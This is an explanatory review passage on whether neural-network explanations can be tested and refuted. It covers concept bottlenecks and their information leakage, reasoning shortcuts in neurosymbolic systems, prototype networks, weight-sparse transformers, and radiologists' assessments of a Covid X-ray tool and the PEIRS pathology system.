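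The fidelity figure for birds may be misleadingly high. If it counts every image for every species, and the 200 species are equally common, a rule for one species that never applied would still agree with the network on about 99.5 per cent of images. For intensive care, the rules disagree with the network about one patient in five, and different training runs mostly produce rules about different concepts. A doctor can refute one of these rules as a description of the network by finding a single patient on whom the two disagree.

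A user can correct a concept's value, as in any concept bottleneck. Editing the rule does not change the network, although she could use the edited rule to make predictions in place of the network. *LogicCBMs* (2025) tries to solve this problem by making the logic a trainable part of the network, so it doesn't have to come from a table drawn up after training.

*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents SELOR, which uses a rule to make each prediction. Given a restaurant review, for example, a deep network reads it and picks a few of its words. A second network estimates how often training reviews with those words were positive, and the prediction depends only on that estimate. On average, SELOR was as accurate as the networks it was built from, and nine people judged 94.4 per cent of its reasons for reviews to be good, compared with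 89.8 per cent for LIME. Users can ban a word without retraining. When Lee and colleagues banned "vegas", accuracy on the 169 reviews concerned rose from 89.94 to 90.53 per cent, which is one more correct review. A user can refute "reviews with these words are usually positive" by counting such reviews, but the count won't show why the network chose those words. Because the network reads the whole review first, it might arrive at "positive" for some other reason and then pick words that support it.

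### Clauses as the units of a network

None of these designs can build "has a car that is both short and closed" out of "has a short car" and "has a closed car", so somebody has to supply it as a concept. The local rules that Srinivasan, Vig and Bain fitted to networks had the same limitation, because they could only join features with "and". Compositional relational machines, from the 2022 paper that compared the two trains, remove this limitation by attaching a clause to every unit of the network.

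The input units have simple clauses. A clause is simple if its conditions lead to a single end point. "Train x has a car y, and y is short" is simple. "Train x has a car y, and y is short, and y is closed" is not, because it ends in two separate conditions. Two operations build all the other clauses:

- *Joining* puts the conditions of two clauses together.
- *Equating* adds the condition that two variables of the same type stand for the same thing.

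The clause that we need takes one step of each:

1. Start with Has_Car(x, y), Short(y) and with Has_Car(x, z), Closed(z).
2. Join them: Has_Car(x, y), Short(y), Has_Car(x, z), Closed(z). This is the reason that train 2 refuted, since y and z may be different cars.
3. Equate y and z: Has_Car(x, y), Short(y), Has_Car(x, z), Closed(z), y = z. One car now has to be both short and closed.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that these operations can build an equivalent of every clause the chosen vocabulary allows, provided all the simple clauses are available. All the joining can be done before any of the equating. There are too many combinations to try them all, so their program picks clauses to combine at random, up to a fixed number of steps. These choices determine which units the network has and how they connect, and ordinary training then sets the weights.

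An input unit outputs 1 if its clause is true of the case and 0 if it is false. For a case a, every other unit i computes

hᵢ(a) = fᵢ(a) · g(Σ wⱼᵢhⱼ(a))

Here fᵢ(a) is 1 if the unit's clause is true of the case and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the units from which unit i was built, wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit j, and g replaces a negative total with zero. The clause therefore works like a gate, an idea that Srinivasan and colleagues took from a 1948 paper by Alan Turing. With invented weights, the units for the two trains look like this:

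| Unit | Clause | Weighted sum | Output for train 1 | Output for train 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has a short car | none (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Has a closed car | none (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Has a short car and has a closed car | 0.8h₁ + 0.5h₂ | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Has a car that is both short and closed | 1.5h₃ | 1.95 | 0 |

The weighted sum of unit 4 is 1.95 for both trains. Train 2 has no car that is both short and closed, so the gate blocks it.

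A clause determines only when its unit can be active, and the learned weights determine how much the unit counts. If the weight of unit 4 were −1.5, its output would be zero for both trains, even though its clause is true of train 1. So a clause is true of the case whenever its unit is active, but it may also be true when the unit is inactive. The last step of the network, which turns the outputs of the final units into an answer, also has learned weights, so a unit might count for or against "eastbound", and you can't tell which from its clause.

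The explanation of an answer is a graph. The clause of the most relevant final unit, for instance the one with the largest output, is at the top, and the clauses it was built from are below it, down to the simple ones. For train 1, unit 4 would be at the top, unit 3 below it, and units 1 and 2 at the bottom. If the top clause is true of a train, all the others are too, because joining and equating only add conditions. But the graph shows only part of the computation, because it leaves out the weights and the other final units that contributed to the answer.

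### Right answers with wrong reasons

Srinivasan and colleagues tested predictive and explanatory fidelity. Predictive fidelity is how closely the machine matches its target model. Explanatory fidelity is the share of cases in which the machine's explanation is acceptable, and it can only be measured on problems where the right reasons are known. The graph had to contain Theory A's clause somewhere if the train was eastbound, but only had to leave it out if the train was westbound. An explanation could therefore pass the test without giving any reason to call a train westbound.

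The experiment used 1,000 generated trains labelled by Theory A, 700 to train the machine and 300 to test it. Both kinds of fidelity were perfect. A clause picked at random from the final clauses true of a train was an acceptable explanation only 40 per cent of the time.

The other problem was to recognise illegal chess positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king, with White to move. A position is illegal if, for instance, the kings stand next to each other or the rook is giving check. Trained on 10,000 positions and tested on 10,000, the machine again classified nearly every test position correctly, but explanatory fidelity was only about 90 per cent. It gave unacceptable explanations for 1,044 positions, all of which it classified correctly. The kings stood next to each other in 1,033 of them.

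Srinivasan and colleagues list 19 faulty clauses that anyone who knows the rules of chess can examine. Under one of them, a position is illegal if the white king is one file to the left of the rook and on a lower rank. The clause sets no condition on the black king. A position with the white king on a1, the rook on b3 and the black king on h8 fits the clause but is legal, so the clause is too general.

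Under another clause, a position is illegal if the kings are on the same rank and on neighbouring files, with the white king on the left. No position refutes this clause, because the kings are then next to each other. The test counted the clause as an error because it is narrower than the accepted reason. A reason for a single position doesn't have to cover all the others, so 90 per cent is probably too harsh a score.

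These counterexamples refute claims about the world, but the unit with the clause about the white pieces was active, and the network may well have relied on it. The network's inventors could also trace some of the errors to their source, which is hard to do with unnamed units. Their definition of "adjacent" treats a file as adjacent to itself, so the network sometimes used "the same file" where the accepted reason says "adjacent". Fixing this would mean changing the definition and probably retraining the network.

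### A machine that can withhold its explanation

Compositional relational machines can also explain other networks. Srinivasan and colleagues used ten collections of about 3,000 chemical compounds each, which the US National Cancer Institute had tested to see whether they slow the growth of cancer cells. A graph neural network, which works on a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them, made predictions about the compounds, and the machine learned to match those predictions. The user gets the machine's explanation with the graph network's prediction only if the two models agree about the compound.

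The machine and the graph network agreed on 81 per cent of compounds on average, so about one prediction in five went unexplained. Always guessing the network's most common answer would have matched it 66 per cent of the time on average. On two collections, this guess would have matched the network more often than the machine did, including one where it would have matched every time, compared with 90 per cent for the machine.

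As with any proxy, a machine that agrees with the network's answer may have a different reason for it, and nobody has a list of acceptable reasons for these compounds. To explain more of the predictions, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest training several machines and using any one that agrees with the network. On one collection, this raised the share of explained predictions from 75 per cent with one machine to 85 per cent with three. The increase is weak evidence that the explanations fit, because there are only two possible answers and at least one of three coin tosses would match the graph network 87.5 per cent of the time.

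The machine can also make the predictions itself, in which case its clauses describe the network actually in use. Groups of three machines that voted on each prediction averaged about 65 per cent accuracy, compared with about 70 per cent for the graph network. Srinivasan and colleagues regard this comparison as preliminary and expect that better choices of clauses and network size could improve the result.

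### Larger networks

All these designs need someone to supply the vocabulary. Radiologists had already scored the ten concepts for knees, and the cancer experiments used definitions of almost 100 chemical relations. Supplying one is harder for concept-bottleneck language models, which route their predictions about text through named concepts. A general-purpose model has to continue texts about anything, so any fixed list of concepts will leave something out. Its designers could let the missing information bypass the concepts, but Koh and colleagues warn that a user can then no longer correct one concept cleanly, because the bypass may carry information about the same concept.

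OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are not built from a predefined vocabulary of concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those in ordinary (dense) models that predict text about equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely impaired performance on that task. This test could have refuted the claim that the circuit performs the task, but it supported it. People still have to find the circuits and name their parts after training, but they have much less to search.

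The comparison with equally good dense models doesn't account for how hard it is to make a sparse model that good. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) says only that such models retain "some language modeling capability", which suggests that they lose a considerable amount of it. OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models together with an existing dense one, adding "bridges" that translate between the internal values of the two. People could then study the sparse model while using the dense one, but the sparse model would again be a proxy, and its explanations of the dense model would be only as good as the translation.

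The 2026 paper also tries to explain single weights. It examines a sparse model for computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model, as a control. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed the paper's two checks for having an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. In the small train network, no train could refute the statement "this weight is 1.5". A claim about what a weight does, by contrast, can fail on new examples, although one weight may belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

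## Whether a network's internal concepts mean what their labels say

A radiologist who rejects "this knee has a bone spur" assumes that the network's value for bone spurs is about bone spurs. The name comes from the people who built the network, and the arithmetic would be the same if they had chosen a different one. So the claim that a concept has a clear meaning needs testing like any other. It contains three claims that can fail separately:

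- *The value tracks the property.* It is high for knees with a bone spur and low for knees without one. We can compare it with a radiologist's judgement on new X-rays, and every clear mismatch is a counterexample.
- *The value carries nothing else.* We can try to predict the arthritis grade from the network's value, and then from the radiologist's label for the same concept. If the value predicts the grade better, it contains information that the label leaves out.
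- *Both of these stay true on new kinds of data.* We can test the network on X-rays from a different machine, or on knees where bone spurs appear without their usual companions.

### How a graded value leaks

Leakage is a failure of the second claim. People usually label a concept as true or false, but networks output graded values. Suppose a network's value for "short closed car" is 0.9 on trains without a triangular load and 0.7 on trains with one. Both values round to the correct label. But the part of the network that computes the answer receives the unrounded values and can learn to treat 0.7 as a sign of a triangular load. The explanation would then mention only the short closed car, although the load affected the answer.

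A network's concept values can carry information beyond what their labels describe, even if nothing in training encourages it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Their data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They then trained a second network to tell from the two concept values whether a digit was odd or even. Given the true labels, it could only have guessed and been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

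The concept values were useful because each depends on how far an image is from the network's boundary between, say, 4s and other digits. Digits other than 4 therefore get different values, even though none of them is a 4. The value for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. Concepts that divided the images at random also leaked information, and the leakage grew with the number of such concepts. So a network's value for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease well even if increased tremors and Parkinson's don't go together in the data.

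Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the network had units for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the answer only when they agree, so someone who knew just them would have a 0.875 chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. The network scored 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third concept. Each unit's value predicted that concept with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

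Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit to capture the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably and sometimes carried information about the other two concepts. They also tried removing correlations between concept values, but this failed too, partly because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in the design that Koh and colleagues had used for knee X-rays (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*). They trained networks with one concept each, and with joint training the error in the predicted grade was between 0.44 and 0.50 for all ten concepts. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value alone gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The single unit must therefore have passed more information about the grade to the answer part than the concept itself contains.

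Independent training gave errors close to those for the true values, because the part of the network that predicts the answer is trained only on people's exact labels and never learns to use gradations in the concept values. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only variant that works as intended.

But even independent training may not make a concept depend on the right part of the image. Heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. Heat maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing ones may not suit this purpose. There is still reason to expect this result, because the bird labels are the same for a whole species, so a network can recognise the species and infer the leg colour without looking at the legs. A better test would be to recolour the legs in a photograph and see whether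 the network's prediction of leg colour changes.

### Measuring leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the second claim in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the network's value for it and Y the correct answer, the concept leaks when

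I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for some other concept j

The first inequality describes leakage about the answer, and the second describes leakage about another concept. In the experiment with digits, I(Cᵢ; Y) is zero because the true value of Cᵢ never varies, so any success above chance reveals a leak. In general, researchers can only estimate these quantities, which is difficult when a network represents each concept by many numbers.

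*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical measure. It compares two simple classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concept labels and one that predicts it from the network's values for those concepts. It repeats the comparison with one concept, two concepts and so on, and averages the second classifier's advantage. A result close to 1 means heavy leakage. In one of the paper's examples, a network that had to recognise men encoded the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

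A network can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimated both kinds of leakage for four designs, using one training run. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design scored 0.002 and had zero leakage between concepts, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, much like the lung-scan networks that Elton criticised. A leakage score therefore needs to come with an intervention that shows whether changing a concept changes the answer.

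### Rounding the values, or allowing a side channel

An obvious remedy for leakage is to round every concept value to true or false. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on two artificial datasets whose concepts are uninformative by design. Graded values gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage, while rounded values gave an accuracy near 0.5, as expected from uninformative concepts. But rounding also discards the network's legitimate uncertainty about a concept. To preserve this uncertainty, the paper also tested running the network several times with random parts switched off, rounding the concept values each time. This improved accuracy on datasets where uncertainty matters, without bringing the leakage back.

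Rounding isn't a complete solution. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the images. Ten such values can distinguish 1,024 kinds of image. Rounded values that are always correct cannot leak by the definition above, but a network's mistakes may form a pattern that the answer part can use. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead adds a component that predicts each internal representation from its concept alone, so that training can discourage the representation from carrying information the concept cannot account for.

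Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the whole effort to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a network restricted to them will be inaccurate. A usable model must therefore let other information through, and the question is whether it can do so without distorting the named concepts.

The proposal gives the network a side channel, a set of unnamed values that pass from the image to the answer part alongside the named concepts. During training, the designers also penalise errors the network makes when its concepts are set to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird images, using a network with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. The network identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. The named concepts were about equally accurate in both.

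Koh and colleagues had warned that such a bypass makes corrections unreliable, and some of these networks hardly improved when they received the true concepts unless the extra penalty was used. With the penalty, the two networks also used the named concepts similarly. For each species, they shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two bottlenecks from different training runs share. Without the penalty, they shared only 2.0.

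Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the claim that leakage makes networks less interpretable can't be falsified until someone names a measure that would show it. One such measure is whether the stated reason is complete. If the network gives different answers for two birds with the same named concepts, those concepts were not the whole reason. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that this happens often. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a network without the side channel explains no more and is far less accurate. That is a good argument for using the side channel, but users should see how much it contributed to each answer. This is easy to calculate here because the answer part only adds up weighted values.

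### All the answers right and all the concepts wrong

The first claim can also be false of a network whose answers are all correct. This is a risk for neurosymbolic systems, in which a network identifies concepts in the input and a fixed logical rule computes the answer from them. Because concept labels are expensive, these systems often learn from the correct answers alone, and their designers rely on the rule to make the network learn the intended concepts.

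Suppose a network looks at two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and training tells it only whether the two bits differ. The rule answers "yes" if the two concept values are different. Now suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True bits | Network's reading | Rule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | yes |
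| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no |

Every answer is right and every concept is wrong. More examples of this task cannot help, because the table already contains all the combinations.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut: the network fits the training answers as well as possible, but its concepts don't match the true ones. Let g be the true concepts of a case, α(g) the network's reading of them, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A reading fits the training data perfectly if

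β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The correct reading, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition, and any other reading that satisfies it is a shortcut. For the two bits, each of the four combinations can be read in two ways that preserve the answer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. This count assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that those concepts determine the answer.

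In a more realistic example, a self-driving car has to stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous if the concepts are reused in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could drive on towards a pedestrian. Proving that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is true would not guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians, because the concept may not detect them.

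The car's explanations could expose this shortcut, even though its answers would not. If the car stops for a pedestrian at a green light and gives "red light" as the reason, a passenger can refute the reason by looking at the traffic light.

### Removing shortcuts

Each part of the condition suggests a repair. One is to restrict the readings α that the network can learn. If a single component reads both bits, one image at a time, only the correct reading and the reversed one remain. Marconato and colleagues tested this restriction on three well-known neurosymbolic systems, keeping 30 nearly perfect models of each. Without the restriction, all the models learned shortcuts when the task was to tell whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd. Between 83 and 100 per cent did when the task was to add two handwritten digits, although the training data contained every pair of digits. With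 the restriction, none did.

This success does not carry over to the two-bit task, because flipping both bits does not change whether the number of 1s is odd. Flipping all three bits does, so training rules it out in the three-bit task. In the addition task, pairs of equal digits determine how the network must read each digit, since 3 + 3 = 6 comes out right only if the network reads 3 as 3.

Another repair is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. If the two-bit network must also output whether both bits are 1, the reversed reading fails on (0, 0). A third repair is to label some of the concepts. A single labelled image of a 0 would exclude the reversed reading. The table shows how well these repairs worked on handwritten digits when the training data contained only some of the possible pairs. All the models already processed each digit separately. The scores are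 F1 for the concepts, which combines missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The same, with concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| The same, with concept labels and an entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| A few pairs, sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
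| The same pairs, products only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| The same pairs, sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often. In the first three rows, the network can swap even and odd digits, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. In the first row, the F1 scores for the answers were between 85 and 99, so someone who checked only the sums would have had little reason to doubt the concepts. Learning sums and products together works well because the sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers, apart from their order.

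Real driving scenes were harder. The system had to choose actions based on 21 concepts. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. With labels, the concept score rose to 60.5, but the action score fell to 68.2. The labels for left turns were poor, and the concepts for those turns stayed wrong.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two digits that can swap places without violating any of the sums. This could help designers find ambiguities before training. But a rule like "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" is symmetrical because traffic law treats the two alike, and changing it to help the network would make it wrong.

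### "This looks like that"

Prototype networks avoid naming concepts and show examples instead. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph of a bird as follows:

1. An encoder turns the photograph into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers.
2. The network compares each patch with its prototypes, typically ten per species. Each prototype is the representation of a patch from a training photograph.
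3. The similarity is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant. For each prototype, only the most similar patch counts.
4. A weighted sum of these similarities gives a score for each species.

The explanation shows the best-matching patches next to their prototypes, as in "this head looks like that head". The network uses these similarities, because the prototypes are part of its computation. According to the 2018 paper, the patches closest to a prototype generally all show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses.

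People will understand such an explanation only if they and the network find the same patches similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) refuted the assumption that they do. Changes to the pixels too small for people to see made a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach better than its head, while the network still named the right species. Such changes moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5 per cent of the photographs tried on one network and 93.0 per cent on another. A training method that protects against them reduced these figures to 34 and 27 per cent, but it also lowered the networks' accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

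In their other experiment, which needed no deliberate manipulation, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people barely notice. The networks' accuracy was about 80 per cent on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45 to 50 per cent on the originals. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, but their explanations still showed patches of birds. When the researchers compressed training photographs of all species at random, accuracy was between 74 and 78 per cent on both kinds of test photograph, and the similarities became less erratic.

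*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) partly addresses this problem. It scores how much each prototype depends on visual characteristics such as hue and shape, so the explanation can specify in what respect two patches are alike. This makes the claim of similarity easier to refute, but the scores cover only the characteristics that someone thought to include.

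### When the best matches do not settle the answer

Even if every similarity means what it seems to, the few that the user sees may not be enough to fix the answer. Soria and colleagues illustrate this with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The names of the prototypes are only for the reader's convenience:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image |
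|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. If the explanation shows only the best match, the reason given is that the bird has a royal beak. The second image has the same best match with the same similarity, so the same reason applies, but it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal and is classified as an emperor penguin.

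An abductive latent explanation is a sufficient reason made up of similarities instead of pixels. We can find one by listing the similarities from highest to lowest. After each step, the unlisted similarities can be no higher than the last one listed, so we give them the values within that limit that most favour the other class and check whether the original answer stays the same. This check needs no solver, because each class's score is a weighted sum. In the first image, the royal beak alone fails the check. Adding the neck patch is enough, because the other three similarities can then be at most 3, and even in the worst case royal scores 95 and emperor 81.

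Such explanations are usually much longer than the ten matches a user typically sees. They needed an average of 8.8 similarities for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars, 41.4 for the small photographs of CIFAR10 and 239.3 for birds. Wrong predictions needed more similarities than correct ones (140.6 against 12.3 for cars), so a long explanation may indicate that the prediction is wrong. A variant that uses the distances between prototypes needed only 8.7 comparisons on CIFAR10 but more than 10,000 on birds.

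Soria and colleagues infer that nearly all the usual explanations are misleading for these networks. The averages don't quite establish this, because a few very long explanations can raise them. As with a solver's counterexamples, the similarities that refute an explanation may be a combination that no photograph would produce. Still, nobody should treat the ten best matches as a guarantee without checking. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to other prototype networks. A proof of this kind shows that the listed similarities determine the network's answer, but it cannot show that a match with a "royal beak" depends on the beak.

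### Fixing the meaning in advance

Marconato and colleagues (2023) assume that true properties, together with irrelevant details such as handwriting style, produce each image. They define a network's concepts as correct if, for every image, the concepts have the same probabilities as the true properties. A weaker condition, disentanglement, requires only that each concept depend on its own property and no other. We can test it by changing one property and keeping everything else the same. For example, if we recolour a bird's legs, only the value for leg colour should change.

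This test is easy to run on artificial images but difficult on X-rays, because nobody can add a bone spur to a knee without changing anything else about the patient. It also cannot replace the comparison with correct labels. The network that reverses two bits passes the test perfectly, since changing one image changes only the concept for that image.

Foundation models could label concepts more cheaply than people can. But Espinosa Zarlenga points out that published networks using such labels still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, which suggests that their concepts leave out relevant information. The method also requires concepts that people can put into words and a foundation model can recognise, which may rule out specialised fields. A network trained on these labels learns to detect whatever the foundation model labels a bone spur, and only a specialist's judgements can show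 whether those labels are correct.

A definition can fix what a concept means, which training on labels cannot do. In a compositional relational machine, a logic program checks clauses such as "has a car that is both short and closed", and training can change a unit's weight but not the meaning of its clause. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) observe that people expect names to match meanings because logic programming works this way. Someone who writes a program to add two digits will use the symbols for the left digit to represent the left digit, while a network trained on sums may use them for the right one.

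However, the logic program can check such a clause only because someone has already described each train as a list of cars with lengths and roofs. If the input is a drawing, a network must first classify each car as short or not, and its concept "short" then needs the same three tests as "bone spur".

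## Whether people refute wrong explanations and what follows

An explanation that is refutable in principle may still go unchallenged because the specialist who receives it finds nothing in it that she can check. She may also object to sound reasons and accept faulty ones. Even if she correctly objects to a faulty reason, the system may give the same reason again.

Counting refutations can't show whether people refute the faulty explanations. Suppose two radiologists each see 30 explanations, 10 of which are faulty, and each refutes 13. One refutes all 10 faulty explanations and 3 sound ones, while the other refutes 3 faulty ones and 10 sound ones. Only someone who knows which explanations are faulty can tell who did better.

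### Thirty chest X-rays

Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays*, built a tool that predicts whether a patient has Covid-19. Two deep networks first look for findings that radiologists have names for. One estimates the probability of findings such as an enlarged heart, and the other looks for two kinds of cloudy area, ground-glass opacity and air-space opacification. A decision tree then uses these findings to make the prediction. The explanation lists the conditions along the tree's path to that prediction.

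The tree classified 97.3 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.5 per cent for a single network trained on the images directly. Khincha and colleagues don't consider this difference significant. But only 30 of the 328 test images showed Covid, so a tool that labelled every image "not Covid" would have been correct about 91 per cent of the time. The tree missed 7 of the 30 Covid cases and the single network missed 4.

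A radiologist from Britain's National Health Service then assessed 30 of the test images. He gave his own diagnosis before he saw the tool's, and he never learned the correct one. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera tabulate his judgements:

| His view of the explanation | Thought the prediction correct | Thought it wrong | Was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
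| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

He faulted 13 of the 30 explanations. In one case, the tool's answer was "not Covid", and one of its reasons was a low probability of air-space opacification. He could refute this reason from the image alone, and replied that the explanation didn't mention an opacification in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid.

The specialist faulted 13 explanations but agreed with the predictions in four of those cases, so a specialist can accept an answer and reject the reason for it. He called an explanation sufficient only when he agreed with the prediction. He may have judged the reasons by the answers, but a careful reader would do the same, because a reason that leads to a wrong answer is too general.

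Thirty images are little evidence of how often specialists would object. Even if these were a random sample of the X-rays he sees, the share of explanations he would fault could be from about 27 to 61 per cent. The sample's contents are also unclear, because Khincha and colleagues list only 20 images, five each of Covid, pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy lungs. Their paper counts 19 agreements with the tool's diagnosis, 6 disagreements and 5 unsure cases, while the later table has 21, 5 and 4. The later paper also reports an accuracy of over 99 per cent for the tool, so it may describe a different version.

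Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera repeated the experiment with a second radiologist, who refuted different explanations, although they don't show the results. They conclude that intelligibility depends on the recipient. But whether a lung contains an opacification doesn't depend on who is looking, so one of the radiologists may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed. The table doesn't show whether this happened, because it compares the explanations with one radiologist's opinion and not with a list of known faults.

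### A reason the radiologist never saw

Nobody had annotated the tuberculosis and pneumonia images for opacities, so Khincha and colleagues labelled the opacities in these images "unknown" and trained the second network to predict this label as well. In the training data, "unknown" therefore always meant that the patient had tuberculosis or pneumonia, not Covid. This may be the tool's most serious flaw, and the radiologist had no chance to object to it.

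The tree uses the predicted probability of "unknown", but Khincha and colleagues left it out of the explanations for simplicity and because they weren't sure that a radiologist would find it useful. They note that it can help with prediction. An explanation that cites only a low probability of opacification may therefore omit the condition that determined the prediction, and a radiologist who checked everything in the explanation could still miss it.

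He also rated heat maps for the same images and found 21 of the 30 at least somewhat useful. But when he compared those 21 with a plain outline of the lungs, which gives no reason for a diagnosis, he preferred the heat map in 5 cases and the outline in 8. He found 18 of the written explanations at least somewhat useful. He preferred 13 of these to a table of the networks' findings, and never preferred the table. This suggests that he valued short reasons in familiar terms, though a reason can seem useful and still be wrong.

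His objections did not change the tool, because Khincha and colleagues had built it once and given it no way to learn from feedback. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera warn that nothing exhausts a user's patience faster than a machine that repeats the same kind of mistake.

### PEIRS

The designers of PEIRS, the pathology tool that accumulated about 2,000 rules in four years, relied on such objections to improve it. Each exchange went like this:

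1. The tool interpreted a patient's test results and showed the sequence of rules behind the interpretation.
2. The pathologist accepted or refuted it.
3. If she refuted it, she supplied a correction, and the tool added or changed a rule so that it gave her answer.

If the tool contained Theory A and misclassified a westbound train with a short closed car, a user might add the exception "westbound if that car is empty". The exception would also apply to later trains.

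Baskar and colleagues summarise results published in 1993 for PEIRS, a tool that interpreted around 500 reports a day. It started with about 200 rules and had 950 after about 120 working days, an average of six new rules a day. The new rules came from a pathologist with no previous programming skills. Both the interpretation and the explanation were right in about 92 per cent of cases, so about 40 reports a day would still have contained a mistake.

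By 2013, a commercial successor using the method had about 3,000 rules and had interpreted reports for roughly 7 million patients over nine years. Its model remained in use until October 2022, interpreting about 8,000 reports a day.

PEIRS shows that a system can improve through refutations, but it relied on those refutations being correct. If the pathologist made a mistake, the mistake became a rule. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera describe two further limits. PEIRS could not form hypotheses of its own, so it could not suggest anything new when the pathologist was unsure. It mainly drew her attention to possible problems in data that could include more than 50 series of measurements. Its vocabulary was also largely fixed, so if two patients needed different interpretations but had the same description in that vocabulary, no exception could separate them.

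### Getting a correction into a network

A neural network usually has no single rule to amend. In a concept bottleneck, a user can correct a concept, but this affects only that case and doesn't change the network's weights. Explanatory interactive learning, an approach associated with Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting, turns the user's objection to an explanation into training data. Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf" because of the snow. The user marks the snow as irrelevant, and the system adds copies of the photograph with other backgrounds, all labelled "wolf". These copies make snow a less useful clue in further training, but the network may still use it.

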